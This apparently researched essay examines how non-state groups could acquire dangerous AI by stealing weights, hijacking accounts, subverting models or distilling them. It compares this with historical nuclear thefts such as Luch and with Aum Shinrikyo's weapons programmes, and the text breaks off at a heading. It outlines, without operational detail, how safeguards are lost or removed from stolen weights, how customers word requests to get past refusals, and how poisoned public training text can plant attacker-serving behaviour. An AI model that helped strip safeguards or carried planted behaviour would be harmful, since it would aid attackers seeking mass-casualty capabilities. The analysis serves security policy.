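# Stealing, hijacking or building: how non-state groups could obtain dangerous AI

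## What it means to seize or to build a dangerous AI system

A non-state actor is a person or group not acting for a government, such as a terrorist organisation, a criminal gang or a lone insider. Analysts of artificial intelligence (AI) security disagree about how such an actor would obtain an AI system capable of serious harm. The actor might build the system itself, steal or secretly gain access to one held by the company that made it, or obtain one that a company has already given away.

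One view is that a non-state group will try to take a dangerous AI system before it tries to build one. The most advanced systems cost more to develop than almost any such group could raise, but a finished system costs little to copy or use, so the group has a strong reason to go after someone else's. Similar reasoning applied to nuclear weapons. The National Academies' *New Dynamics in Nuclear Terrorism Pose New Risks* reports that in the 1990s the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to buy Russian nuclear technology and al-Qaeda allegedly tried to buy nuclear weapons and material, both without success. Whether the reasoning carries over to AI depends on how people make, run and guard these systems.

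### Training a model and running one

The core of an AI system is a model, which is essentially a very large collection of numbers. Developers start with a network of simple processing units joined by connections of adjustable strength. They train the network by feeding it enormous quantities of text, pictures or other material, and an algorithm adjusts the connection strengths each time the network makes a mistake. The final strengths are called the model's weights. According to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, training a leading model occupies tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing such a system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A model at or near the highest capability of its time is called a frontier model.

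Running a model, which engineers call inference, means passing a question through the finished weights and collecting the answer. It needs good chips, but far fewer than training does and for far less time. In *Securing AI Model Weights*, the research organisation RAND (2024) put the computing cost at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). At that rate, a novel of a hundred thousand words would cost about 67 cents. Newer "reasoning" models use more tokens because they write out long intermediate steps before answering, but running them still costs a tiny fraction of what training does.

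Most people who use a frontier model have no access to its weights. The developer keeps the weights on its own computers, and users send requests through a chat page or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program query another. This arrangement suits the developer commercially and also allows safeguards. Developers train the model to decline certain requests, filter its inputs and outputs, and watch for customers who behave suspiciously.

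Filters and monitoring run on the developer's machines, outside the model, so anyone who steals the weights leaves these safeguards behind. The model's training to decline requests is part of the weights, as are many other safeguards according to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), so the thief takes those too. But anyone who holds the weights can also retrain them, and Bengio and colleagues describe several ways malicious users can remove such training. Nobody is in a position to watch them do it.

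Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. People can run these open-weight models on their own computers or rented ones, which greatly benefits researchers and small companies. However, the developer can no longer monitor how the model is used, and it cannot reverse the release. Websites that host the model can remove it, which stops casual users from getting it, but copies survive elsewhere.

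### Which capabilities count as dangerous

A dangerous AI system, as meant here, can give serious help with cyberattacks or with weapons of mass harm, chiefly biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Help counts as serious only if it lets a group do something it could not have managed through patient online searching.

A recent Indian case did not involve a dangerous AI system in this sense. Daniel Byman and V. S. Subrahmanian, in CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* (2026), cite a report that the main accused in a Delhi bombing of November 2025 had used YouTube and ChatGPT to learn how to make an explosive device. That is plainly a harmful use of AI, but YouTube was apparently a fair substitute for ChatGPT, and the weapon was conventional.

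How many models clear the higher bar is disputed. According to Bengio and colleagues, several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their own tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. That is weaker than showing that they would. *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, a 2026 article from the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, finds limited evidence that such tools significantly improve terrorists' operational capabilities. If that holds for every model, it is too early to ask how a group would acquire a dangerous one. The question becomes urgent as soon as one model clears the bar, and developers who restrict their models are acting as though that point is close or already past.

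### Why taking looks easier than making

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) argues that many more actors would have the means to misuse a frontier model than to create one, because creating the most advanced models then cost tens of millions of dollars and using one cost vastly less. The cost of creating a frontier model has since risen to hundreds of millions, which widens the gap.

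According to RAND, someone who wants to reproduce a model's weights needs everything the original developer needed: the chips, the training data, and the accumulated improvements in method. RAND says that someone who already has the weights needs enough computing power to run them and the model's architecture, the plan of how the numbers fit together, which a thief might be able to infer from the weights. A frontier model fills terabytes of storage and will seldom run on a home computer, but a group can rent the computing power.

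*Certified Safe* (2024) slightly overstates the case when it says that having a model's weights is functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself, without the expense. Banerjee points out in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that the weights reveal the architecture but little else about how the developer works, so a thief gets the model without learning how to make the next one. This matters to a state trying to catch up with a rival, but hardly at all to a group planning a single attack.

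*Artificial Influence* (2023) points out that a thief can copy stolen model weights without limit and spread them across the internet, but cannot copy a stolen centrifuge or load of uranium ore. A terrorist group could therefore obtain the weights without a competent hacker of its own if another thief, perhaps one who believes on principle that all models should be free, posted them where the group could find them.

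Training a frontier model would also be a sharp departure from how terrorist groups usually work. Byman and Subrahmanian describe these groups as conservative, short of money and rarely staffed by elite engineers. They adopt technology that others have proved. A failed experiment can expose the whole network, and guns and several types of bomb still accounted for over 80 per cent of attacks in the past decade.

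Yet Byman and Subrahmanian expect terrorists to rely overwhelmingly on commercial models and open-source tools; they do not predict theft. The claim that a group will seize dangerous AI rather than build it has two steps, and each needs its own evidence. The easier step is showing that the group will not build. Showing that it will seize also requires showing that nothing equally dangerous is on sale or free to download. The claim is therefore strongest for a capability found only in guarded models, which anyone without a state's budget would have to take from the owner. The claim is only about which route such groups will take, not whether they are a greater danger than states, which Banerjee, for one, doubts.

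### What the group ends up with

"Seizing" covers three acts, which differ in what the attacker ends up with. The other two routes are building a system and downloading one.

| Route | What the group ends up with | Can the owner put a stop to it? |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing | A permanent copy of guarded weights, with safeguards it can remove | No |
| Hijacking | Use of a model that stays on its owner's computers | Yes, on noticing |
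| Subverting | Influence over a system that others run | Yes, on finding and undoing the change |
| Building | A model of its own, trained at its own expense | There is no other owner |
| Downloading | A permanent copy of weights that the developer published | No |

Stealing means taking a lasting copy of the weights, and most writing on the subject focuses on it. RAND grades both attackers and defences against theft on five-step scales. Hijacking is less demanding, since somebody with another person's login can use a model without moving terabytes of data or finding any chips. But the hijacker's access is precarious, because each request passes through the owner's machines, where the owner may be keeping records, and access can end at any moment. Some safeguards also remain in place, depending on whose access the hijacker is using. A customer who pays for an account and lies about the purpose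 is a different case, because the developer granted the access and the wrong is in how the customer uses it.

Subverting fits the word "seizing" least well, because the attacker changes how a model or an AI product behaves while its owner goes on running it. The attacker acquires no new knowledge or skill, but benefits from the system's position, for instance inside a weapon or a bank's software. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, separate sabotage, which makes a model worse at its job, from subversion proper, which plants behaviour that serves the attacker. The broader sense of "subverting" includes both. The attacker may not need to break in, since developers train on public text, which anyone can write, but an outsider cannot control whether the planted material survives the developer's filtering. Banerjee and Aarne think terrorist organisations are moderately likely to attempt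 subversion and less likely than states to succeed. They leave criminal gangs off their list of main suspects because it offers so little profit.

Building means training a model oneself. A group that downloads an open-weight model and trains it a little further on its own material has not built a model in this sense, because the original developer did the expensive part. Nor has the group seized one, since the developer made the weights available to everyone. The distinction matters for defence because better security at the developer's data centre cannot keep a group from obtaining a model that the developer has published.

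Distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of a stronger one, falls between seizing and building. Anderljung and colleagues describe how researchers at Stanford University tried in 2023 to recreate ChatGPT for less than $600 by further training Meta's LLaMA model on sample answers from an OpenAI model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls distillation adversarial when someone collects the answers covertly, often in breach of the developer's terms. Adversarial distillation resembles theft because it takes capability from a guarded model without the owner's consent, but the copyist does not obtain the weights and must still do some training. The quality of the copy depends partly on how many answers the copyist can collect and how much computing power is available. The copy also lacks the original's safety measures.

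### Three rival views

The first rival view is that open weights make theft unnecessary. RAND agrees that there is no value in securing particular copies of a model that is already public. Banerjee applies similar reasoning to the price of stolen frontier weights, which are worth little extra if open-weight models trail the frontier by only a couple of months. Bengio and colleagues put the lag at less than a year at the start of 2026. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* (October 2026) reports researchers' view that China's embrace of such models is closing its gap with the United States. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) suggests that publicly releasing weights capable of helping with weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than theft by a rival superpower.

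The length of the lag is an imperfect test, however. If last year's frontier model was already dangerous, an open-weight model one year behind is dangerous today. But a thief still has something to gain, even when the lag is short, if only this month's restricted model has the dangerous capability. Better evidence for this view would be open-weight models passing the same tests that led developers to restrict their own models, and police or intelligence records of groups running downloaded models for serious purposes.

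According to the second view, ordinary paid access is enough, because a group can buy a subscription and word its requests to get around the safeguards. Whether this works depends largely on how well the safeguards withstand a determined customer, and accounts differ. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang cite systems that withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded, and argue that identity checks let a provider block a user who keeps trying. Bengio and colleagues, writing a year later, acknowledge progress but find that attackers still succeed at a high rate. Evading the safeguards is weak evidence for this view unless the resulting answer is of serious help. Stronger evidence would be attacks in which an ordinary account supplied something the attackers could not otherwise have obtained. The view is less persuasive where developers keep their most dangerous models off general sale.

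Only the third view, that falling costs will make building practical, holds that groups may build their own systems. Pilz and colleagues, in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), describe an "access effect" in which more actors can reproduce a given dangerous model as training becomes more efficient and requires less computing power. *Artificial Influence* acknowledged in 2023 that training a language model like GPT-3, at a cost in the millions, was potentially within the budget of some well-funded terrorist groups. The rising price of frontier models does not refute this view, because a group needs a dangerous model, not necessarily the best one. The relevant evidence is how the cost of reaching a fixed level of dangerous skill changes each year, compared with what actual groups can spend and whom they can recruit. However, whatever makes training cheap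 for a criminal gang makes it cheap for universities and companies first, and some of them publish their weights, so by the time a gang could afford to build a dangerous model, it might well be able to download one instead.

The best evidence for the original claim would be attempts by non-state groups to reach guarded models when comparable ones were freely available, together with a wide and lasting gap between guarded and downloadable models on dangerous tasks. An absence of thefts is harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but that could be because security was good, thieves were discreet, or nobody had yet had a reason to try.

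## Nuclear material: why theft is the feared route, and what has been stolen

Unlike model weights, nuclear material has a long record of confirmed thefts, and one of the thieves later explained how he did it. These thefts help test the idea that a group will steal what it cannot make, which they support only in part. Employees have repeatedly stolen material that no terrorist group could produce, but as far as anyone knows, they acted on their own initiative and never reached a terrorist buyer.

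### Why the material is the bottleneck

Every nuclear bomb needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Uranium is highly enriched when at least 20 per cent of it is uranium-235, the form needed for a bomb, and weapons grade at about 90 per cent. Plutonium forms in nuclear reactors and is separated when a processing plant extracts it from the used fuel.

Matthew Bunn, a nuclear security specialist at Harvard University, has long argued that whether a terrorist group could ever have a bomb depends on its access to plutonium or highly enriched uranium. In *Reducing the greatest risks of nuclear theft & terrorism*, Bunn (2009) judges that making either material is beyond the plausible capabilities of any terrorist group. Producing them took more than 90 per cent of the effort of the Manhattan Project. John Mueller, a political scientist who thinks the danger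 of nuclear terrorism is greatly exaggerated, agrees that terrorists could not make the material themselves. In a chapter for the Cato Institute, he writes that stateless groups cannot make weapons-grade uranium now, and probably will not be able to in the foreseeable future, because it requires an industrial-scale effort.

Bunn reports that government studies in the United States and elsewhere have repeatedly concluded that a technically sophisticated group with nuclear material might well manage to build at least a crude bomb. In one of these studies, the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment judged that a small group with no access to secret literature could "possibly" do it. These cautious judgments describe what a capable group might achieve, not what any known group was close to achieving. But if they are even roughly right, the material is the only ingredient that a determined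 group could not obtain by its own efforts.

A group might also receive the material, or a complete weapon, from a friendly government. Bunn and Mueller both think this very unlikely, since investigators could trace a bomb to its source and the donor would face devastating retaliation. Mueller adds that finished weapons are poor targets for thieves because their owners guard them closely, can store them in pieces, and fit them with devices that wreck the weapon if it is tampered with. That leaves stolen material, which Mueller says most leading experts consider the most likely route. Bunn concludes from the same reasoning that states could prevent nuclear terrorism altogether if they kept all their weapons and material under tight control.

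Stealing uranium is only partly comparable to stealing model weights, which are a finished product. A group that stole uranium would skip the hardest part of building a nuclear weapon, but it would still have to do the rest, perhaps over many months and with a real chance of failure.

### The theft at Luch

One of the first well-documented thefts of weapons-usable material took place in 1992 at the Luch Scientific Production Association in Podolsk, south of Moscow. Luch developed nuclear reactors for spacecraft, according to PBS, the American public broadcaster, and the thief, Leonid Smirnov, had worked there for over 25 years. He was a foreman, and PBS's *Avoiding Armageddon* describes him as in charge of inventorying and weighing uranium waste. He gave his own account in a 1996 Frontline interview titled *Yuri Smirnov*, which gets his first name wrong.

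Smirnov's motive was financial, not political. Prices in Russia were rising much faster than wages that year, he had no savings, and he panicked. He then read a newspaper article about people who had stolen 1,200 grams of uranium, and realized that he handled better material every day.

Luch's accounting method made the theft possible. A plant that processes uranium never gets all of it back, because some spills and some collects in pipes and ducts. Accountants therefore compare what went in with what came out and write off a certain difference as "irretrievable loss". Luch allowed a loss of about 3 per cent. Smirnov realised that if he worked very neatly, the true losses would stay well below that, and he could take about 1 per cent without pushing the total over the limit. He also did the weighing and recording, so the plant relied on him to report any missing uranium.

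He took uranium 25 to 30 times between May and September, usually 50 to 70 grams at a time, while his colleagues were out smoking. Nobody searched bags at the gate, and there were no radiation detectors at the exits. He kept the material in a jar on his balcony. By the end he had 1,538 grams of uranium enriched to about 90 per cent.

In *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider*, Camp, a specialist at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, calls the 3 per cent limit unusually high and estimates that Smirnov took only 1 per cent of the facility's material. That implies a total of around 150 kg, so the plant's rules would have treated a loss of 4.5 kg, three times what Smirnov took, as routine. A percentage is a poor way to set such a limit, because the permitted loss grows with the size of the operation while the amount needed for a bomb stays the same. Camp notes that the International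 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, recommends basing the limit on the quantity needed for a weapon, and suggests that security staff might want a much lower limit still.

Smirnov stopped because he had passed the figure in the newspaper article and was losing his nerve. In October he set off for Moscow with the uranium to look for a buyer. At Podolsk station he ran into some neighbours who had stolen batteries from the factory where they worked, and the police arrested them all. When the officers turned to his luggage, he told them what was inside. Potter and Sokova (2002), in *Illicit Nuclear Trafficking in the NIS*, a review of cases from the former Soviet Union, also record that police caught him during an unrelated investigation. Luch had not noticed anything missing. A court gave Smirnov three years' probation.

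Smirnov's plans for selling the uranium were hopeless. He meant to walk around Moscow reading the names of firms and dropping hints, and he expected at most 500 dollars, about two years' salary and enough for a refrigerator and a gas stove. He knew he had far too little uranium for a bomb. Most of what is known about his method comes from his own account four years later, when he had an obvious interest in seeming harmless, but the investigators' figure for the quantity does not depend on it. The case is more worrying for what it shows about the plant, where an amateur with no accomplices removed weapons-grade uranium some two dozen times. He failed only because he stood next to the wrong people on a railway platform.

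### What other thieves have taken

The Luch theft was typical in that the thief was an insider. Bunn and Sagan (2014), in *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats*, report that insiders carried out or assisted every theft of nuclear material whose circumstances are known. In the remaining cases, loose material was taken without anyone noticing, and they infer that insiders were responsible for those too. This is a reasonable inference, since an outsider would find it hard to take uranium powder unnoticed. Background checks would probably not have stopped Smirnov, whose employer had trusted him for decades and who became a thief only when his circumstances changed.

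Potter and Sokova list 18 significant incidents involving fissile material in or from the former Soviet Union up to 2001. In most of the early cases, an employee in money trouble acted alone, then tried to sell the material through friends or incompetent middlemen. The buyers usually turned out to be undercover police or intelligence officers. The authorities promptly noticed missing material only once, in July 1993, when Russian security forces discovered that fuel rods were missing from a naval base at Andreyeva Guba and arrested the thieves the same day. Most of the other cases were discovered through a sting, a tip, a customs search or luck. Bunn says the same of confirmed cases in general, and concludes that other thefts may have gone undetected.

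Some incidents are more disturbing than Smirnov's. About 2 kg of 90 per cent enriched uranium disappeared from a physics institute in Sukhumi, in the breakaway Georgian region of Abkhazia, between 1992 and 1997, while fighting kept inspectors away. It was still missing when Potter and Sokova wrote. In 1998 Russia's security service said that it had stopped a conspiracy by workers at a nuclear facility in the Chelyabinsk region to steal 18.5 kg of material, a much more ambitious theft than a lone employee with a small container could attempt. An official later confirmed that the material was highly enriched uranium.

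In 2011, a sample of highly enriched uranium was seized in Moldova after a former policeman brought it to the capital, Chisinau, in a shopping bag, on its way to a prospective buyer (Center for Public Integrity, 2015). It was the third such sample to pass through the city in just over a decade, and all three appeared to come from the same restricted military installation in Russia. Offering a sample suggests that the seller has more uranium, or at least wants the buyer to think so.

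### Reading the IAEA's figures

Thefts of bomb material make up a small share of the incidents in the IAEA's database. According to Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026), member states reported 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025. Of these, 730 were thefts or attempted thefts, and almost 55 per cent of the thefts happened during authorised transport. The share in transport has risen to nearly 70 per cent over the past decade. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the stolen material is still missing in more than 59 per cent of the transport cases.

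Very little of this concerns material that could go into a bomb. Most of the stolen or lost items were radioactive sources from industrial or medical equipment, which thieves often want for resale or as scrap metal. These sources can be dangerous to anyone who handles them, but they cannot produce a nuclear explosion. Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026) reports that 14 per cent of incidents involved nuclear material, a category that includes ordinary uranium that cannot be used directly in a weapon. States reported 20 thefts in 2024, according to the Japanese research agency JAEA, and 18 of them involved industrial sources in the two least dangerous categories.

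The IAEA (2019) fact sheet gives a breakdown for weapons-usable material up to the end of 2018. The counts below leave out small plutonium devices such as smoke detectors and neutron sources.

| What the IAEA concluded about the incident | All incidents | Highly enriched uranium | Plutonium |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Trafficking or malicious use, confirmed or likely | 285 | 12 | 2 |
| Intent undetermined | 965 | 3 | 1 |
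| No link to trafficking or malicious use | 2,247 | 18 | 1 |
| Total | 3,497 | 33 | 4 |

Thirty-seven of the 3,497 incidents, or about 1 per cent, involved highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and only 14 of those had a confirmed or likely connection with trafficking or malicious use. Most of the seizures were of a few grams. According to the IAEA, the latest seizure involving kilograms was in 1994, and the number of incidents with the most worrying types of nuclear material has fallen significantly over the last two decades.

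The large share of thefts that happen in transport is a poor guide to the risk of a bomb, because those thefts are mostly of industrial equipment that contains a radioactive source. The finding about insiders comes from the much smaller set of cases involving nuclear material, where the typical thief worked at the site. If a government moved guards from uranium stores to delivery vans because of the transport figure, it would leave nuclear material less protected.

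The official count is also incomplete, because states report voluntarily and some prefer not to. When Potter and Sokova wrote, the IAEA's database lacked six of the 18 incidents on their list, including Luch and a case from 2000 in which, according to Russia's nuclear regulator, somebody tried to sell 3.7 kg of uranium enriched to 21 per cent. That would be a kilogram seizure well after 1994. The count may also include false cases. Potter and Sokova doubt a 3 kg seizure in St Petersburg that Russia did report, because they found no independent corroboration and no sign that anyone had stood trial. Annual totals are also a poor guide to trends in crime, since the IAEA attributes the jump from 147 incidents in 2024 to 236 in 2025 to states reporting older cases late.

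### Thieves who had no terrorist customers

*A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (Bunn, 2006) found no confirmed successful theft of fissile material that appeared to be the work of terrorists or people they had recruited, and no known case that seemed to involve a real buyer. Among incidents since 1993 that the IAEA groups as trafficking, some of which were frauds, almost 86 per cent were for profit and fewer than 2 per cent were "malicious use", according to BusinessLIVE's *Trafficking of radioactive material limited, IAEA data shows* (2024).

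Bunn also found no confirmed terrorist attack on a nuclear site or shipment that was clearly meant to obtain weapons or material. He calls this something of a puzzle, because some research reactors that ran on highly enriched uranium had no more protection than a night watchman and a chain-link fence, and terrorists had overcome much stronger defences elsewhere. He suggests that they may not have known which sites held suitable material, may have feared the manhunt after an open assault, or may not have been ready to use what they took. Since these groups passed up what looks like the easiest way to seize material, we should be cautious about predicting that a group will steal something simply because it is valuable and badly guarded.

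Some groups did look for nuclear material. Al-Qaeda tried to buy some, and Osama bin Laden met two Pakistani nuclear scientists shortly before the attacks of September 2001. Russian officials confirmed two cases of terrorist teams, presumably Chechen, scouting secret nuclear weapon stores. At a Russian trial in 2003, prosecutors described a businessman who had offered $750,000 for stolen plutonium on behalf of a foreign client. Bunn thinks the client may have had terrorist links. But al-Qaeda, like Aum Shinrikyo before it, seems to have preferred buying material to stealing it, and buyers and sellers had great difficulty finding one another. Each had reason to suspect that the other was a swindler, a murderer or a policeman, and Smirnov came to believe that any real buyer would have killed him.

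There is equally little evidence that terrorists have tried to recruit nuclear workers. The training slides in Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Preventing Leaks, Attacks, Theft, and Sabotage* (2018) cite research that found no known case of jihadists actively recruiting a nuclear insider for theft or sabotage, and no discussion of the idea in their writings. The slides also mention Ilyass Boughalab, who passed a security review in 2009, had access to a vital area of the Doel 4 reactor in Belgium, and left in 2012 to fight with terrorists in Syria. There is no suggestion that he took anything. His case shows that a terrorist recruit could hold such a job, but not that terrorists would think to use him.

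Selection bias weakens all of this evidence, as Bunn acknowledges. The police catch amateurs who offer uranium to strangers, but they might never detect a competent thief who already has a buyer. Still, if a hidden trade had flourished for thirty years, we might expect at least one confirmed case of a terrorist group obtaining the material.

### Mueller's objection, and the reply

Mueller mainly argues that even a group that found a willing thief would still face most of its difficulties. It would have to complete a long series of difficult steps, and failure at any of them could end the plot. Bribing insiders means relying on greedy confederates, brokers and money handlers, any of whom might betray the group or sell it something useless. An armed raid would set off an immediate chase. Mueller suspects that terrorist groups have looked briefly into the possible routes and concluded that the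 enormous effort was very unlikely to succeed.

He borrows one version of the argument from the analyst Michael Levi, who divided the plot into 20 steps. As Kwok summarises it, each step may be "not impossible", but completing all 20 is close to impossible. If the steps are independent, a group with a 90 per cent chance at each would succeed about 12 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent a step, its chance drops to about 1 per cent, and at 50 per cent to roughly one in a million.

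These figures also show that we can't estimate the risk from the number of steps alone. Nobody knows the odds at each step, and modest disagreements about them change the result by orders of magnitude. The steps are also unlikely to be independent, since a group clever enough to get through the first ten is probably better than average at the rest. A group may be able to retry a failed step, and several groups may try over the years. Mueller argues persuasively that a nuclear attack wouldn't naturally follow from a theft, but his argument is less persuasive as evidence that the risk is negligible.

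In 2006 Bunn noted that informed estimates of the chance of a nuclear terrorist attack on a major city within ten years ranged from 1 to 50 per cent. His own model, using numbers he offered only as plausible, gave 29 per cent. No attack occurred in those ten years, but that was the more likely outcome even on his model's estimate. Bunn thinks a far smaller risk would still justify a broad range of precautions. If an attack would do $4 trillion of damage, a 1 per cent chance per decade amounts to an expected loss of $40 billion per decade.

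Bunn would focus those precautions on preventing theft. Of the many steps a plot requires, theft is the one a government can most reliably make harder. Before a theft, the authorities know exactly where the material is. Afterwards it could be anywhere, in a quantity small enough to fit in a suitcase and with radiation too weak for border officials to detect easily. Bunn compares border searches to a football team defending on its own goal line, with the line stretched across thousands of kilometres. Mueller's reasoning supports this priority, because halving the chance of success at any essential step halves the plot's overall chance.

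Mueller and Bunn are also closer on policy than they first appear. Much of Mueller's anger is at the wars and near-wars that fear of nuclear weapons has encouraged, above all the 2003 invasion of Iraq, in which he counts well over 100,000 dead. Bunn also rejects the idea behind that war, that hostile states are the most likely source of a terrorist's bomb. Fences, scales and detectors at a uranium store are cheap compared with a war, and someone who thinks nuclear terrorism very improbable can still favour them.

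### The protections that followed

Governments spent much of the two decades after Luch closing security gaps like those Smirnov had used. The United States paid for improvements at scores of sites in the former Soviet Union and elsewhere, chiefly through the Nunn-Lugar programme. Bunn reports that by 2009 Russia had generally repaired the worst weaknesses of the 1990s, such as holes in fences and exits without radiation detectors. The UN Security Council also passed a resolution obliging every state to protect nuclear material effectively, but it did not specify what effective protection required.

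Camp thinks three changes would have helped to detect or even prevent the Luch theft: a rule that nobody handles the material alone, physical measures such as checks and radiation monitors at the exits, and a stronger security culture among staff. The two-person rule deals directly with the smoking breaks that Smirnov exploited. Better accounting would reveal a loss while there is still some hope of finding the culprit. Accounting does not carry over well to AI, because copying a file of model weights leaves the original in place, so a stocktake would find nothing missing.

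None of these measures works if the people applying them cooperate with the thief. The Chelyabinsk plot involved a group of employees, and having a second person present doesn't help if that person is an accomplice. Honest employees can also be coerced. Bunn recalls a 2004 robbery in Northern Ireland in which thieves kidnapped the families of two bank managers and forced the managers to open the vault, which needed both of their keys. Guards can be a weakness as well. The head of security at Seversk, a huge Russian plutonium and uranium plant, said that corruption was widespread among his guards and that they patrolled with no ammunition in their guns.

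Removing the material avoids these problems, including theft by trusted employees. Operators can convert a research reactor to fuel that is unsuitable for a bomb, or close a reactor that few people use, and the government can then take the old fuel away. Bunn counted some 130 research reactors still running on highly enriched uranium in 2009. He gave priority to the most vulnerable ones, reasoning that thieves choose sites where they expect to succeed, so a few weak sites account for most of the risk. Removal has progressed far since then, and Hiroshima for Global Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024) lists South America, Central Europe and Southeast Asia as regions with no high-risk nuclear material left.

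The effort has lost momentum recently. Heads of state met regularly to discuss nuclear security between 2010 and 2016, but the subject has since passed to lower levels of government. In *Nuclear Security Threat Assessment*, written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) in 2025, Roecker says attention to it is at its lowest point in decades. NTI scores countries on how well they protect nuclear material and facilities. In its latest index, conditions had worsened for the first time in the countries with the most to protect. Roecker attributes the decline to growing stocks of separated plutonium, less openness between governments, and more violence and instability. Progress on guarding against insiders has stalled. The drop in reported incidents may have made it easier for governments to lose interest, but it could also mean that the protections are working.

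Roecker believes that the threat has grown. His most relevant example is Ethan Melzer, an American soldier who belonged to an extremist group called the Order of Nine Angles. Melzer passed on classified details of a base in Turkey that a military journal later identified as housing US nuclear weapons. He wanted to cause a massacre rather than steal anything, but according to Roecker he had joined the army to advance the group's aims, so he was already an extremist when he became an insider, unlike a trusted employee who later goes wrong. Roecker also warns that AI could help an attacker learn more quickly how to build a crude device. If so, it would lower some of Mueller's later hurdles, but the group would still have to obtain the material.

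## Aum Shinrikyo and the 2001 anthrax letters

No terrorist group could make its own fissile material, but chemical and biological weapons don't require any ingredient that hard to make, so a group that wants them can choose between building and seizing them. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that failed to buy a nuclear weapon, set up its own laboratories in the 1990s and eventually killed about 20 people with nerve gas. In 2001 somebody mailed anthrax bacteria to American journalists and politicians, and five people died. The FBI blamed a scientist at a US Army laboratory who had permission to handle the bacteria at work. If the FBI was right, one employee carried out a deadly biological attack, which Aum's biologists had failed to do over several years.

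### A cult with money and scientists

Aum began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, preached that the world was about to end and that only his followers would survive. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* puts its membership in Japan at about 4,000 in 1989 and 10,000 by 1995. It had more followers in Russia. According to the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), most officials and experts who spoke to investigators put the worldwide total between 40,000 and 60,000.

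The cult pressed members to hand over everything they owned. It also ran noodle shops and a computer retailer, sold Asahara's bathwater at $20 a bottle, and apparently collected $9.2 million from one community in return for leaving. Japanese government estimates put its assets at about $1 billion. A glossary published with Bleek's article gives a range of $300 million to $1 billion, and even the low end is far more than most terrorist groups ever have.

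Aum organised itself like a government, and its science ministry reportedly had over 300 members. The chief chemist is said to have joined because the cult had better research facilities than his university. But RAND's *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor* (2005) describes many of the staff as second-rate scientists, despite their degrees from Japan's best universities. Aum attracted them with promises of unlimited funds and a chance to do original research. None of the staff was clearly a nuclear physicist.

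In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on Japan's parliamentary elections and won hardly any votes. Asahara then decided that Aum should bring on the apocalypse itself. By then his followers had murdered a member who wanted to leave, a lawyer who represented members' families, and the lawyer's wife and baby son.

### Three weapons programmes

The nuclear programme achieved nothing. Asahara led a delegation to Moscow in 1992, and the cult reportedly paid the head of Russia's Security Council between $500,000 and $1 million. Kiyohide Hayakawa, one of Aum's leaders, visited Russia eight times in 1994 and kept a notebook containing the words "Nuclear warhead. How much?" It is unclear whether he ever asked anyone who could answer. RAND suggests that Russian officials may have suspected a foreign intelligence operation, or feared the consequences of selling nuclear technology to a foreign sect.

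In 1993 Aum also bought a sheep farm in Australia, took out mineral licences and sent 25 people there, partly to mine uranium. They found little, and Australia refused to let key members back in. RAND presents this as a switch from buying to building, but Hayakawa was still travelling to Russia in 1994, so Aum seems to have pursued both at once.

The biological programme lasted longer and also failed. Aum set up its first weapons laboratory in 1990, according to The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror*. That year it released what it hoped was a deadly toxin around Japan's parliament, the Imperial Palace and other sites, but nobody noticed. Bleek reports that one member nearly drowned after falling into a tank of the supposed toxin but showed no sign of poisoning.

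When Aum turned to anthrax in 1992, it avoided ordinary suppliers, presumably because the police could trace a purchase, and apparently tried and failed to steal bacteria from a laboratory. A sympathiser then provided a strain used in vaccines, which does not cause the disease. Aum's releases in 1993 may have killed some birds and pets but apparently harmed no people.

The man in charge of Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons work had studied veterinary medicine and done doctoral research on viruses, but he lacked practical experience with bacteria. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary, led a Center for a New American Security (CNAS) study that drew on interviews with the cult's leaders. In CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), he says that biological work requires a "hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow written instructions. Asahara, the cult's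 founder, explained the failure differently, concluding that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

Chemical weapons suited Aum's staff better, and the cult could buy first-rate equipment on the open market. It built a plant meant to produce thousands of kilograms of the nerve agent sarin a year. The plant made the sarin for the cult's first major attack, but an accident disabled it in the summer of 1994, and Aum failed to recruit Russian engineers to restart it.

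That first attack took place in June 1994 in Matsumoto, where three judges were about to rule on a land dispute involving the cult. It killed seven people by early counts and eight according to The Strategist. On 20 March 1995, cult members released sarin on five Tokyo subway trains. Early reports gave 12 deaths, and a later count in Lawfare gives 13, with 6,252 injuries. Police raided Aum's buildings within two days. Japan executed Asahara and 12 senior members in July 2018, according to the Cult Education Institute's *25 years after Tokyo subway attack*.

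### What Aum stole

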